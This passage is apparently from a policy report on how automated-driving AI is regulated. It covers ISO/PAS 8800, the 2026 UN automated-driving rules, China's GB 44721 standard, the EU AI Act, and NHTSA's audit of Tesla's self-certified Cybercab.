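Under ISO 26262 alone, an assessor could inspect the detector's code and test results, but would have no list of data requirements to compare the images with. In the example, making that comparison under ISO/PAS 8800 reveals the shortage of heavy rain and the irrelevant German signs before training begins. An assessor can also challenge a decision, such as using another camera, because the developers have to give a reason for it.

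ISO/PAS 8800 also answers some of the questions from the Swedish workshops. It has one annex on performance measures and another on identifying software units within a neural network. It leaves developers to decide how much coverage is sufficient, which combinations are viable, and how similar two cameras need to be. Two companies could both follow the specification even if one required a score of 0.90 and the other 0.99.

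A fixed score would not suit every use. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a system that estimates how much charge is left in a battery, where mean average precision would be meaningless. Leaving the choice of score open is less helpful when the specification offers little guidance. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the specification's methods incomplete for large language models in vehicles, with only a few short sections on keeping a model's behaviour in line with human values.

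### Uptake and obstacles

There is little public evidence that carmakers use the specification. In August 2025 the Chinese carmaker Geely became the first to have its AI safety process certified, according to SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025). SGS helped write the specification and sells the certificates, so it has an interest in presenting this as a milestone. A rival certifier, TÜV Rheinland (2026), completed its first certification a year later, for the research and development centre of Dongfeng, another Chinese carmaker. Other companies may follow the specification without a certificate.

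Both certificates cover how a company works and not any particular model or vehicle. A certified company could still build a poor stop-sign detector.

Engineers seem to struggle most with keeping requirements and tests up to date. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners from companies including Volvo, Scania and Aptiv, as well as three researchers. The interviewees said that teams retrain models and replace sensors faster than they revise the requirements and repeat the tests. Eventually the written requirements no longer describe what the system does. Saeeda and Abraham call this backlog "requirements debt".

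ISO/PAS 8800 could add to the backlog, because it calls for more documents that have to agree with each other. If the company in the BSI example changed its camera, it would have to recheck whether the training images were representative, how box size relates to distance, and how the network copes with haze. The standards change too. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists more than 30 ISO documents then in preparation. One engineering manager told Saeeda and Abraham that tests which used to come only from Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, now vary from country to country.

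Two interviewees described opposite ways of judging a model. A machine-learning engineer accepted a model that had become worse at something if it had improved at something more important. A solution architect calculated accuracy in every scenario and used the worst result. The first approach is practical when every retraining makes something slightly worse, but it can let a gain in daylight offset a loss in fog. A single mAP for all conditions also lets gains offset losses, but without anyone having to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.

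The interviews are weak evidence about how common these problems are. Most participants worked in or around the Swedish car industry, and nobody measured how far the tests had fallen behind. Some categories are based on very little evidence, such as a remark about moving to quantum computers. The paper discusses ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 but not ISO/PAS 8800, which was published only three to six months before the interviews.

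### A revision, and a target of one failure in 10,000 hours

ISO is already replacing the specification. It marked the specification for revision in February 2026, abandoned its first two replacement projects, and in October registered two parts of a full International Standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the terms, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts will give details for machine learning. The German standards body DIN lists two related projects from June, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026).

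Chinese and American experts are leading an international project meant to supply numbers. Li Bo, of China's automotive standards institute, described its aims in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026). Li gave a maximum failure rate for automated driving of one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems.

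How strict this limit is depends on what counts as an incident. At an average of 25 mph, 10,000 hours is 250,000 miles, which is about how far human drivers in the IIHS study went between police-reportable crashes. If an incident means such a crash, the limit only requires a car to match the average city driver. The limit is much stricter if any dangerous mistake counts.

Dividing the limit among subsystems produces targets that no image collection of this size could verify. Suppose the stop-sign detector gets 1% of the total, or one failure per million hours, and the car passes two stop signs an hour. If every missed sign counts as a failure, the detector can miss at most one sign in two million. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about six million different signs without a miss. However, a car can also learn about stop signs from a map, and a missed sign does not always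 lead to danger. The engineers could therefore set a looser target for the network, but they would need evidence that the map is correct and that it doesn't tend to be wrong about the same signs the network misses.

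## The 2026 United Nations rules: approval by safety case, with few requirements specific to AI

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary, but in many countries companies will need approval under the UN rules before they can sell an automated vehicle. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026), the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on a company's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service.

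### Two texts with different legal force

The forum adopted two texts with a shared technical basis because its members belong to different treaties. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), from the law firm Covington, explains how the texts differ.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
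| Main users | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binds the countries that apply it | A template that each country may turn into national law |
| Approvals | Countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals | None until a country writes its own rule |

Most countries that use the 1958 treaty have type approval, a legal system in which an authority must approve a vehicle type before it is sold. The United States instead lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. American support for the GTR does not oblige American manufacturers to do anything. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that decides after its national process that it cannot adopt a GTR only has to send the forum a written explanation.

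Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) quotes François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that drafted the rules, as saying they create a framework to "legally enable fully autonomous vehicles". This overstates their effect in China and the United States, where the GTR does not by itself legalize such vehicles.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force either. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027.

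Both texts cover Level 3 and above, so they do not apply to driver assistance. A car like the Model A or Model B that Cummings and colleagues tested with an inflatable dummy would not need a safety case under them.

### What a manufacturer must show

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning the way it organises its safety work, including who is responsible for what and how staff report problems. The authority audits this system. An auditor would quickly have noticed that Uber's unit had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

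An audit can also become a check on paperwork. According to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, the groups writing guidance for the rules considered a proposal in July 2026 to check that companies have training plans, instead of expecting them to develop competence through structured training. Having such a plan would not have given Uber an experienced safety manager. Another proposal removed the word "effective" from a passage on communication channels.

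The manufacturer must also test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on the road. UN News reports that the test environments, including simulators, must meet "strict credibility criteria". But a simulator's credibility depends on what it is used to test. Luo and colleagues found a close match for distances between vehicles, but that is little evidence of how well the same simulator reproduces headlights on wet tarmac.

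The safety case makes claims and supports them with arguments based on this evidence. The authority now has to judge an argument, whereas under a traditional braking regulation a tester runs the prescribed test and reads off the result. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads the university's research on safe autonomy, calls this a departure from traditional vehicle regulation. The authority can also run some confirmatory tests of its own.

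The safety case must show that the ADS is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than the average driver, the benchmark used to calculate Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets each manufacturer explain how it applies the standard and does not presume that any approach is better than another. The American consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) objects that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria for judging it.

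After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report to the authority. According to Consumer Reports, this includes prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on significant ones and periodic reports on trends. Consumer Reports wants the United States to go further and require companies to report miles driven and any use of remote assistance.

Monitoring would be more useful if it caught problems before anyone crashed. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on possible warning signs, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best indicator, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Most alarms would still be false, because normal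 driving is so much more common than crashes. But the indicator could help an authority compare two software releases, since close following is far more frequent than crashes and a change would show up sooner.

### What an assessor would ask about pedestrians at night

Suppose a manufacturer seeks approval for a driverless car that will drive in a city at up to 50 km/h. One claim in its safety case is that the car detects pedestrians at night early enough to stop. An assessor might ask the following illustrative questions, which do not come from the rules.

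| Part of the case | Question | An answer that should worry the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which pedestrians does it cover? | Adults walking upright |
| Required distance | What road surface did you assume? | Dry tarmac |
| Argument | Why would lidar detect someone the camera misses? | "Each sensor rarely fails" |
| Simulation | How closely do simulated detection distances match real ones at night? | A comparison made in daylight |
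| Track and road tests | How many different people and outfits did you use? | Thousands of images of a few people |
| Software updates | Which night tests do you repeat after retraining? | Only those related to the change |
| Monitoring | What would show you that the claim is wrong? | A collision |

The required distance follows from the car's speed $v$, its reaction time $\tau$ and its deceleration $a$:

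$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 metres to stop. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², it needs about 31 metres. A system that detects people reliably at 25 metres would therefore meet the claim on a dry road but not on a wet one. The manufacturer could then improve the system, make the car drive more slowly in the wet, or exclude wet nights from the ODD.

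The argument about two sensors depends on whether their misses are independent. If the camera and the lidar each missed one pedestrian in 100, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian in one case in 10,000. But heavy rain degrades both sensors. If the lidar missed one in ten of the pedestrians that the camera missed, both would miss one in 1,000, which is ten times as many. An assessor should therefore ask for the measured rate at which both sensors miss the same pedestrian in rain.

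By the rule of three, showing directly that the car misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 would require testing it with about 3,000 different pedestrians without a miss. Few manufacturers will stage that many tests on a track in the dark, so most of the evidence will probably come from simulation and recorded drives. The assessor could have the manufacturer repeat a random sample of the simulated tests that the car passed on a real track at night.

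To compare the car with a careful human, the manufacturer also needs to test humans. It could ask attentive volunteers to drive the same course and record when they notice each dummy. Volunteers who know a dummy is coming will watch the road more closely than ordinary drivers, so this would tend to make the benchmark stricter.

All these questions concern what the manufacturer wrote. In Tempe, Uber could have written a well-supported claim about pedestrians near crosswalks and left out people crossing elsewhere. An assessor checking the document line by line would have found nothing wrong. To find the gap, an assessor would have to ask where else people cross the road, or run a confirmatory test in which a dummy with a bicycle crosses an unlit road far from any crosswalk.

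### What the rules require of AI

The summaries of the rules by NHTSA, UN News and Inside Global Tech list no duty that applies only to AI. A neural network seems to fall under the same general duties as any other software that drives the car. Delegates had discussed AI for years before adopting the rules but had agreed on little that was binding.

The working party began discussing AI in December 2020. By November 2023 it had a draft resolution with definitions and principles, and Britain wanted to add best practices and a method for assessing AI. In January 2024 the working party renamed the draft a "guidance document". In March, Canada and the European Commission thought the forum did not need to endorse even this, because the technology was still changing, but the carmakers' association OICA wanted it endorsed. The forum adopted the text that June under an even more modest title, according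 to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024).

The paper recommends that companies validate AI systems before deployment and respect data-protection law. Its most concrete recommendation is that a function be certified again if an AI update would significantly change it. Because retraining a neural network can have side effects, a manufacturer has to test the new version to know whether the update was significant.

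The working party received more specific proposals while it drafted the rules. The 2025 document list on GlobalAutoRegs includes a European Commission proposal on data storage for end-to-end systems and a Warwick proposal for guidance on assessing AI datasets. In December 2025, OICA and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA submitted a "Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence". The title implies that the draft already contained a statement on AI and that the industry wanted different wording.

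In October 2026, after the vote, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end models need requirements of their own. It sees advantages in these models, which respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps. But it is concerned that outsiders cannot see how the models reach decisions, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. Japan wants members to identify and discuss the issues before considering amendments.

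Better records could partly solve the reproducibility problem. Investigators can replay a frozen network's decision if the car stored all the network's inputs, although even a perfect replay would not explain why the network chose the path it did. The rules require a data recorder, but to make replay possible it would have to store camera images as well as speeds and warnings.

The Netherlands made a different proposal the same month. It would require organisations to have an AI management system, meaning procedures for handling data, developing and testing models, controlling changes and monitoring the results. Authorities would audit these procedures, so they would not need AI tests specific to each product or a new approval whenever a company updates its model.

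Waymo installed its November 2025 fix for the school bus fault across its fleet in under two weeks. Waiting for an authority to approve it would have left a known fault on the road for longer. But the fault came from an earlier update, the August release. An audit of procedures could establish that Waymo compares each new version with the old one, but the auditor would have to look at the results of the comparison to learn that vehicles running the August release drove past buses. A reasonable compromise would let companies install urgent repairs at once and require them to give the authority a list of the recorded situations in which the new version behaves differently from the old one.

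Another gap in the rules affects conventional software as well as AI. In September 2026 Britain reported that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no provision on how to assess them, and that some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. Two authorities could therefore check the same requirement differently, or one might not check it at all. Because countries recognise each other's approvals, a car that passed a weak assessment in one country could go on sale in the others. The working party has set up a workshop, due to run until November 2028, where authorities can compare their interpretations.

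Delegates also have to decide what a car should do when its remote support fails. Such a failure stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco during the blackout. A British paper suggests possible requirements for such failures.

The guidance on interpreting the rules should come up for adoption in March 2027, some weeks after Regulation No. 185 takes effect. A new drafting group, whose work will include end-to-end AI, is due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026 in The Hague. Under its mandate, the group is expected to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with drafts by January 2028 and January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The forum must then vote on them, so some requirements for AI may not take effect until 2029 or later. Under the mandate, proposals should also be "performance based and technology neutral", which could rule out detailed requirements for neural networks.

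### The argument for technology-neutral rules

Supporters of neutral rules argue that detailed ones would soon be out of date. The drafting group began work in 2019. If it had written a test for the list of objects that a perception program produces, the test could not have been applied to a pure end-to-end model, which produces no such list. Fixed tests also take a long time to agree on. In November 2026 another UN group discussed night-time pedestrian tests for automatic braking, including details of the lighting and the dummy. It agreed on entry into force in September 2028, with a transition until 2030 or 2031.

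However, some requirements for AI would last much longer. A rule that doesn't mention any particular kind of network could require developers to prevent data leakage and to report results separately for rain, fog and darkness.

Another premise is that regulators should judge a vehicle by what it does, since a pedestrian is equally safe whether a network or a hand-written rule applies the brakes. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor-vehicle administrators, supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. The argument is not decisive, because an authority observes the vehicle in only a small sample of situations, and information about the training data helps it choose them. If the training images include almost no heavy rain, an assessor who knows this will ask for a test in heavy rain.

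Neutral rules also leave the choice of evidence to the manufacturer, which knows its own system best, including its weak points, but has a commercial reason not to dwell on them. Consumer Reports warns that in the United States, where no authority has to approve a vehicle before sale, a safety case without independent assessment could become an unreviewed self-attestation. Under Regulation No. 185, an authority does review the case, but it depends on the manufacturer for most of the data. Suppliers could make this harder. A British paper on approving an ADS separately from the car lists the possible withholding of information as one difficulty.

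The approach therefore depends on assessors being able to recognise a bad argument and notice what is missing from a good one, which is its weakest assumption. A fixed test can expose a fault that nobody suspected, as the test with the inflatable dummy did when the car sped up at the end of three Model B runs. A safety case is unlikely to reveal such a fault unless the manufacturer has found it or the assessor thinks to ask about it.

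Authorities could reduce the risk by adding to the safety case a few fixed tests that a vehicle must pass to be approved, although passing them would count for little by itself. The public would probably like this, since 79% of American adults in a Consumer Reports survey supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect people and objects as well as a human does. The guidance could also list questions about training data and retraining. The guidance creates no new obligations, according to a May 2026 draft described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), but such a list would make assessors less likely to overlook a gap.

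### China's more detailed standard

China published its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and lorries. It applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's delegate told the UN working party in January that the national rule builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

For example, the section on emergency stops, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, covers what a Level 3 car must do if the driver does not take over when asked. The car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the car. The UN text leaves more to the manufacturer. In September 2026 Canada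 was still asking for examples in the text of where a vehicle may come to rest, such as on the shoulder or in a parking space.

Specific requirements like China's are easy to turn into standard test scenarios. A tester can put the car in the middle lane, ignore its request to take over, and watch where it stops. Every manufacturer then faces the same test, and the result depends less on the assessor's judgement. However, developers can tune a system to a published scenario, so a pass may be weak evidence of how the system handles slightly different situations.

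A test can also pass a car for behaviour that is dangerous in the circumstances. In October 2023, a Cruise car tried to pull over after a collision, which is normally the safe response, and dragged the pedestrian trapped underneath it. A tester who checked only whether the car reached the roadside would have passed it. The Chinese standard requires the manoeuvre to minimise safety risks, but an assessor still has to think of a case in which any movement is dangerous.

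### Type approval and the AI Act in the EU

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has set EU type-approval rules for the ADS of fully automated vehicles since 2022. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation No. 185 to its type-approval system soon after the UN vote.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, largely leaves vehicles to the type-approval system. Its requirements for high-risk AI, which cover matters such as data quality, record-keeping and robustness, do not apply directly to software covered by vehicle type approval. Instead, the Commission must take them into account when it writes new type-approval rules for AI that serves as a safety component. A carmaker would therefore have to meet the act's data requirements for a pedestrian detector only if the Commission wrote them into those rules.

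## United States self-certification and the Tesla Cybercab

In the United States, no authority approves a vehicle before it goes on sale. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agency checks afterwards, and only when it suspects a problem. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified it under standards that mostly assume a human driver.

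### What the federal standards test

The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and how well a vehicle protects people in a crash. The braking standard for cars, FMVSS 135, is typical. In one of its tests, a driver presses the pedal at 100 km/h and the car must stop within 70 metres, an average deceleration of about 5.5 m/s². A pass shows that the brakes are strong enough, but not that software would brake for a pedestrian.

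No federal standards test whether an ADS drives competently, so a robotaxi could run red lights and still comply with all of them. The closest is the automatic braking standard, which covers only braking for a vehicle or mannequin ahead.

This gap exists because the federal government has long regulated vehicles while the states license drivers. The software in a robotaxi replaces the licensed driver but does not have to pass a driving test.

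NHTSA can still act against dangerous driving by an ADS, because manufacturers must recall vehicles with a safety defect even if those vehicles meet every standard. The recalls of Waymo's and Cruise's software relied on this duty. An investigation usually starts with complaints, crash reports or a petition from the public. If NHTSA's preliminary evaluation finds enough cause for concern, the agency upgrades it to an engineering analysis and can eventually order a recall.

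NHTSA therefore depends on companies to report their crashes, as its 2021 standing order requires. In August 2025 it opened an audit into why Tesla's reports were arriving late. Tesla said that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem. NHTSA planned to check whether any reports were still missing (NHTSA, 2025).

Even complete crash reports provide little evidence about the safety of a small fleet. Suppose 50 Cybercabs each drive 100 miles a day. At the rate IIHS found for human drivers in cities, they would have about one police-reportable crash in seven weeks. At twice that rate they would have about two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A fleet of 1,000 would have about 20 crashes in the same seven weeks at the human rate and about 40 at twice that rate. That difference would be clear, but only after 1,000 cars were on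 the road.

### The missing brake pedal

Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab met all "applicable" standards. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles on the day of the launch. According to NHTSA's opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers the process and technical data behind the certification, particularly how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply.

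A week later NHTSA sent Tesla a special order, a legal demand for sworn answers. CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) describes several of the order's 21 requests. In one, NHTSA quotes the rule in FMVSS 135 that a foot control must activate the brakes, and asks how a car without a pedal complies. In others, it asks whether a human can drive the car with temporarily attached controls, and whether Tesla relied on such controls to certify it.

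Temporary controls would give the tester a pedal to press in the braking test. But federal law prohibits manufacturers from making required safety equipment inoperative, so Tesla would have to explain why it could remove the pedal afterwards. The order does not establish that Tesla used temporary controls.

Tesla's other possible defence is that rules about a driver's controls do not apply to a car without a driver. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects the company to argue this. The argument is reasonable for some rules, such as the one requiring turn signals to cancel when the steering wheel turns back, which cannot apply to a car without a steering wheel. When NHTSA adapted its crash-protection standards to vehicles that only an ADS can drive, Teslarati reported that the agency had called manual controls in such vehicles "logically unnecessary".

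However, NHTSA amended those standards instead of treating them as inapplicable. It is now rewriting others and has proposed removing the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only an ADS can drive, as Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. An agency might amend a rule only to remove doubt, but NHTSA also told Tesla in the order that a manufacturer cannot certify compliance with the existing rule without a foot-operated brake. Tesla's position on the pedal therefore looks weak, although it has not published its reasoning.

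NHTSA also demanded any evidence that the Cybercab fails a standard, including evidence from tests that Tesla considered invalid. This is a good demand to make of any company that tests its own product, because the company could otherwise run ten tests, discard the two failures as invalid and report a perfect record.

According to *NHTSA Presses Tesla* (Scott, 2026), the fine for not answering fully is up to $27,874 a day. The headline figure of $139 million is the cap for a related series of violations, and a single continuing violation would take more than 13 years to reach it, even at the maximum daily fine.

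Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's response contains one sentence, which declares the entire file confidential. Outside engineers therefore cannot check the answers, although NHTSA can read them. Tesla was aiming to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, according to *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (EconoTimes, 2026).

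### Why Zoox has a production limit and Tesla does not

Amazon's Zoox tried the same approach first. In 2022 it self-certified a robotaxi that has no manual controls, and NHTSA began an investigation. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes a standoff of about two years, after which Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. NHTSA simplified the application process in 2025 and granted the exemption in July 2026, which let Zoox start charging passengers.

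An exemption lets a company build vehicles that do not meet certain standards, but the law limits Zoox, which asked for one, to 2,500 a year. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wants to build millions of Cybercabs. By self-certifying the Cybercab instead of asking for an exemption, Tesla avoids the limit unless NHTSA successfully challenges the certification.

The law also lets NHTSA attach terms to an exemption, so the agency can ask for information about the software before a fleet grows. But neither an exemption from the rules on pedals and mirrors for Zoox nor a certification for Tesla shows that the company's cars drive well.

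### Whether NHTSA is examining the driving software

The certification audit hardly covers the Cybercab's driving. *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the agency was looking at the vehicle and not the software, and the opening document supports this. The special order does include questions about the Cybercab's operating cities, roads and speeds, but these concern its ODD rather than how well it drives there.

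The audit could therefore find that Tesla broke the law over a pedal no passenger would use, or clear a car that drives badly, without anyone checking whether the car stops for pedestrians.

Other NHTSA files do concern Tesla's software. Most cover Full Self-Driving (FSD), which, despite its name, is a driver-assistance system when Tesla's customers use it.

| File | Vehicles | Question | Evidence at the start or in the latest letter |
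|---|---|---|---|
| Certification audit | Cybercab | Did Tesla have grounds to certify the car? | The launch in Austin |
| School-zone petition | Driverless Model Y and Cybercab | Does the ADS speed in active school zones? | Four reports, no crashes |
| Poor-visibility investigation | Teslas with supervised FSD | Does FSD notice that it cannot see well, and warn the driver? | Nine crashes |
| Traffic-law investigation | Teslas with supervised FSD | Does FSD detect and obey signals, signs and lane markings? | 62 complaints, 14 crash reports, 4 media reports |

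Only the school-zone petition directly concerns how the Cybercab drives. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that a member of the public submitted the petition in September with links to three videos. NHTSA opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to grant it, so a full defect investigation had not yet begun. Three videos are weak evidence of how often the cars speed, but every car with the same software may share the fault. A tester could easily check for it by riding through school zones while the reduced limit is in force and recording the speed.

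NHTSA asks much more searching questions about supervised FSD. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, it asks Tesla for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and which poor-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise. It also asks for comparisons between versions and for Tesla's definition of "regressions", which in software testing usually means things that worked in an earlier version and have stopped working. An assessor of a learned component would want all of this information, but Tesla can list only the weaknesses it knows about.

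The letter also covers monthly mileage in each driving mode, which companies do not have to publish, and an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers that document relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of driving with cameras alone. Those limits matter for the Cybercab, which also relies on cameras and uses Tesla's FSD technology.

A finding about supervised FSD would not automatically apply to the Cybercab. The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. A Cybercab has no driver, so it would have to slow down or stop by itself, which may require different software. NHTSA could still ask Tesla the same questions about detection distances in the Cybercab.

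The main weakness of these questions is that NHTSA asked them only after nine crashes. Condon reports that one of the crashes under investigation killed a pedestrian. The preliminary stage began in 2024, and in July 2026 the agency was still collecting basic performance data. Under type approval, an authority could ask for such data before the first car goes on sale.

### New guidance, a federal bill and state permits

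In the past year, NHTSA has announced work on eight sets of rule changes, including changes to the rules on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors. The agency says these would remove unnecessary barriers to automated vehicles, and has stressed that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes this work. The changes it lists would settle whether a car like the Cybercab needs a brake pedal, but would not add a test of how the car drives.

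NHTSA addresses driving competence through voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026, it opened a docket for public comments on updating its ADS guidance. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the about 15 possible chapters include safety cases, verification and validation with advanced testing methods, and "behavioral competencies", the driving tasks an ADS should be able to handle. Others cover remote assistance and monitoring after deployment, both of which were at issue in Waymo's problems in San Francisco and Austin.

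The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, and NHTSA may extend it. The agency intends to publish draft chapters one at a time and combine them later. Good guidance could give careful companies something to follow and courts or states a benchmark. But a company that ignores it breaks no rule, and few developers submitted the earlier voluntary safety assessments.

As introduced in the House, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require developers to prepare a safety case and would raise the limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year. The higher limit would give a company like Tesla less reason to avoid the exemption process.

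States can set conditions for using automated vehicles on their roads. California has the most elaborate system. Its motor-vehicle department issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment, and its Public Utilities Commission issues permits for carrying passengers. The department can withdraw a permit quickly, as it did with Cruise in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. But it relies mainly on what companies submit and does not give the ADS a driving test.

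Texas, where Tesla launched the Cybercab, passed a law in 2025 requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless service. To get it, a company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic laws and that they comply with federal safety standards. For federal compliance, Texas relies on the self-certification that NHTSA is now auditing. After Uber's crash in Tempe, the NTSB recommended that Arizona have experts review applications to test automated vehicles. Arizona has not yet responded.

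### Why federal testing rules have changed slowly

Cummings, who joined NHTSA as a senior safety adviser in late 2021, blames both the industry and a lack of expertise in government. She wrote in IEEE Spectrum that federal and state transport departments have too few people who understand the technology deeply. She wants them to raise pay, place staff in university laboratories and reward professors for working in government. Her experience inside the agency gives her opinion some weight, but she is also a professor recommending a larger role for universities.

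The July letter to Tesla suggests that by 2026 at least some NHTSA staff understood the technology well. But checking the answers takes far more people than writing good questions, because someone has to review all the test results, internal messages and crash recordings the agency requested. A shortage of experts could therefore explain why investigations take years. It explains the lack of a driving standard less well, because NHTSA has found the staff to work on eight other sets of rules. Those rules are easier to write, however, since removing a pedal requirement takes less expertise than defining competent driving.

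Industry pressure is harder to measure. Cummings blames companies for exaggerating what their systems can do and for having too much influence on the debate. Axios reported that Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, told investors the company had "a great relationship" with NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, and regarded the agency as a partner. NHTSA still opened an audit within hours of the launch and demanded sworn answers a week later. The relationship may matter more for the rules NHTSA chooses to write. But the Trump administration openly wants fewer barriers to automated vehicles, so it may have chosen the same priorities without any industry pressure.

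Companies' interests also differ. Zoox accepted a production limit and has good reason to want Tesla to face one too. Waymo supports fuller reporting of mileage, which would probably make its competitors look worse.

The limits of NHTSA's legal authority explain part of the delay. The agency would need a new law to adopt the UN system of type approval. Federal law also requires each safety standard to be practicable and stated in objective terms, such as a stopping distance of 70 metres. The central requirement of the UN rules, that a vehicle be "at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver", might not qualify, because two assessors could disagree about whether a car had met it.

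However, the law does not prevent NHTSA from testing driving behaviour. The automatic braking standard already contains objective tests of how a car reacts to a mannequin. NHTSA could write similar tests for red lights, school buses with their stop arms out, and pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Failing one of these tests would be a good reason to keep a car off the road.

When NHTSA refused in 2020 to make safety assessments compulsory, it said the methods were not ready. This is a serious argument against detailed standards. The automatic braking standard covers a much simpler function, and in November 2026 the agency proposed giving carmakers two more years to meet it. A standard for a whole ADS could take even longer and be out of date by then.

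The argument is much less convincing as a reason not to collect information. NHTSA does not need an agreed measure of safe driving to ask every robotaxi company for its monthly mileage, its detection distances in fog and a list of what each new release does worse. It has already asked Tesla for most of this information about a system that still has a human driver.

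## Proposals to change the systems-engineering process

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how far its cameras can detect objects in fog, a question a developer could answer before selling a car. Several groups of engineers want to make developers answer such questions early by changing systems engineering, the process by which a team turns a goal into requirements, a design, tests and a maintenance plan. Missy Cummings published one of the broadest proposals in 2023.

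### Requirements that start with the AI's weaknesses

Cummings proposes in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* that engineers find out where an AI is brittle before they decide what it should do. A brittle algorithm cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions, as she explains in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021). For example, lane-keeping software may fail when snow covers part of a line, even though a human driver can guess where the line runs.

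She lists 14 matters to settle at this stage. Four concern the AI's limits: when and how it is brittle, which real-world constraints make it brittle, how much context matters, and how to map and communicate the boundaries of its competence. Engineers should also decide whether the requirements need to state an acceptable level of uncertainty.

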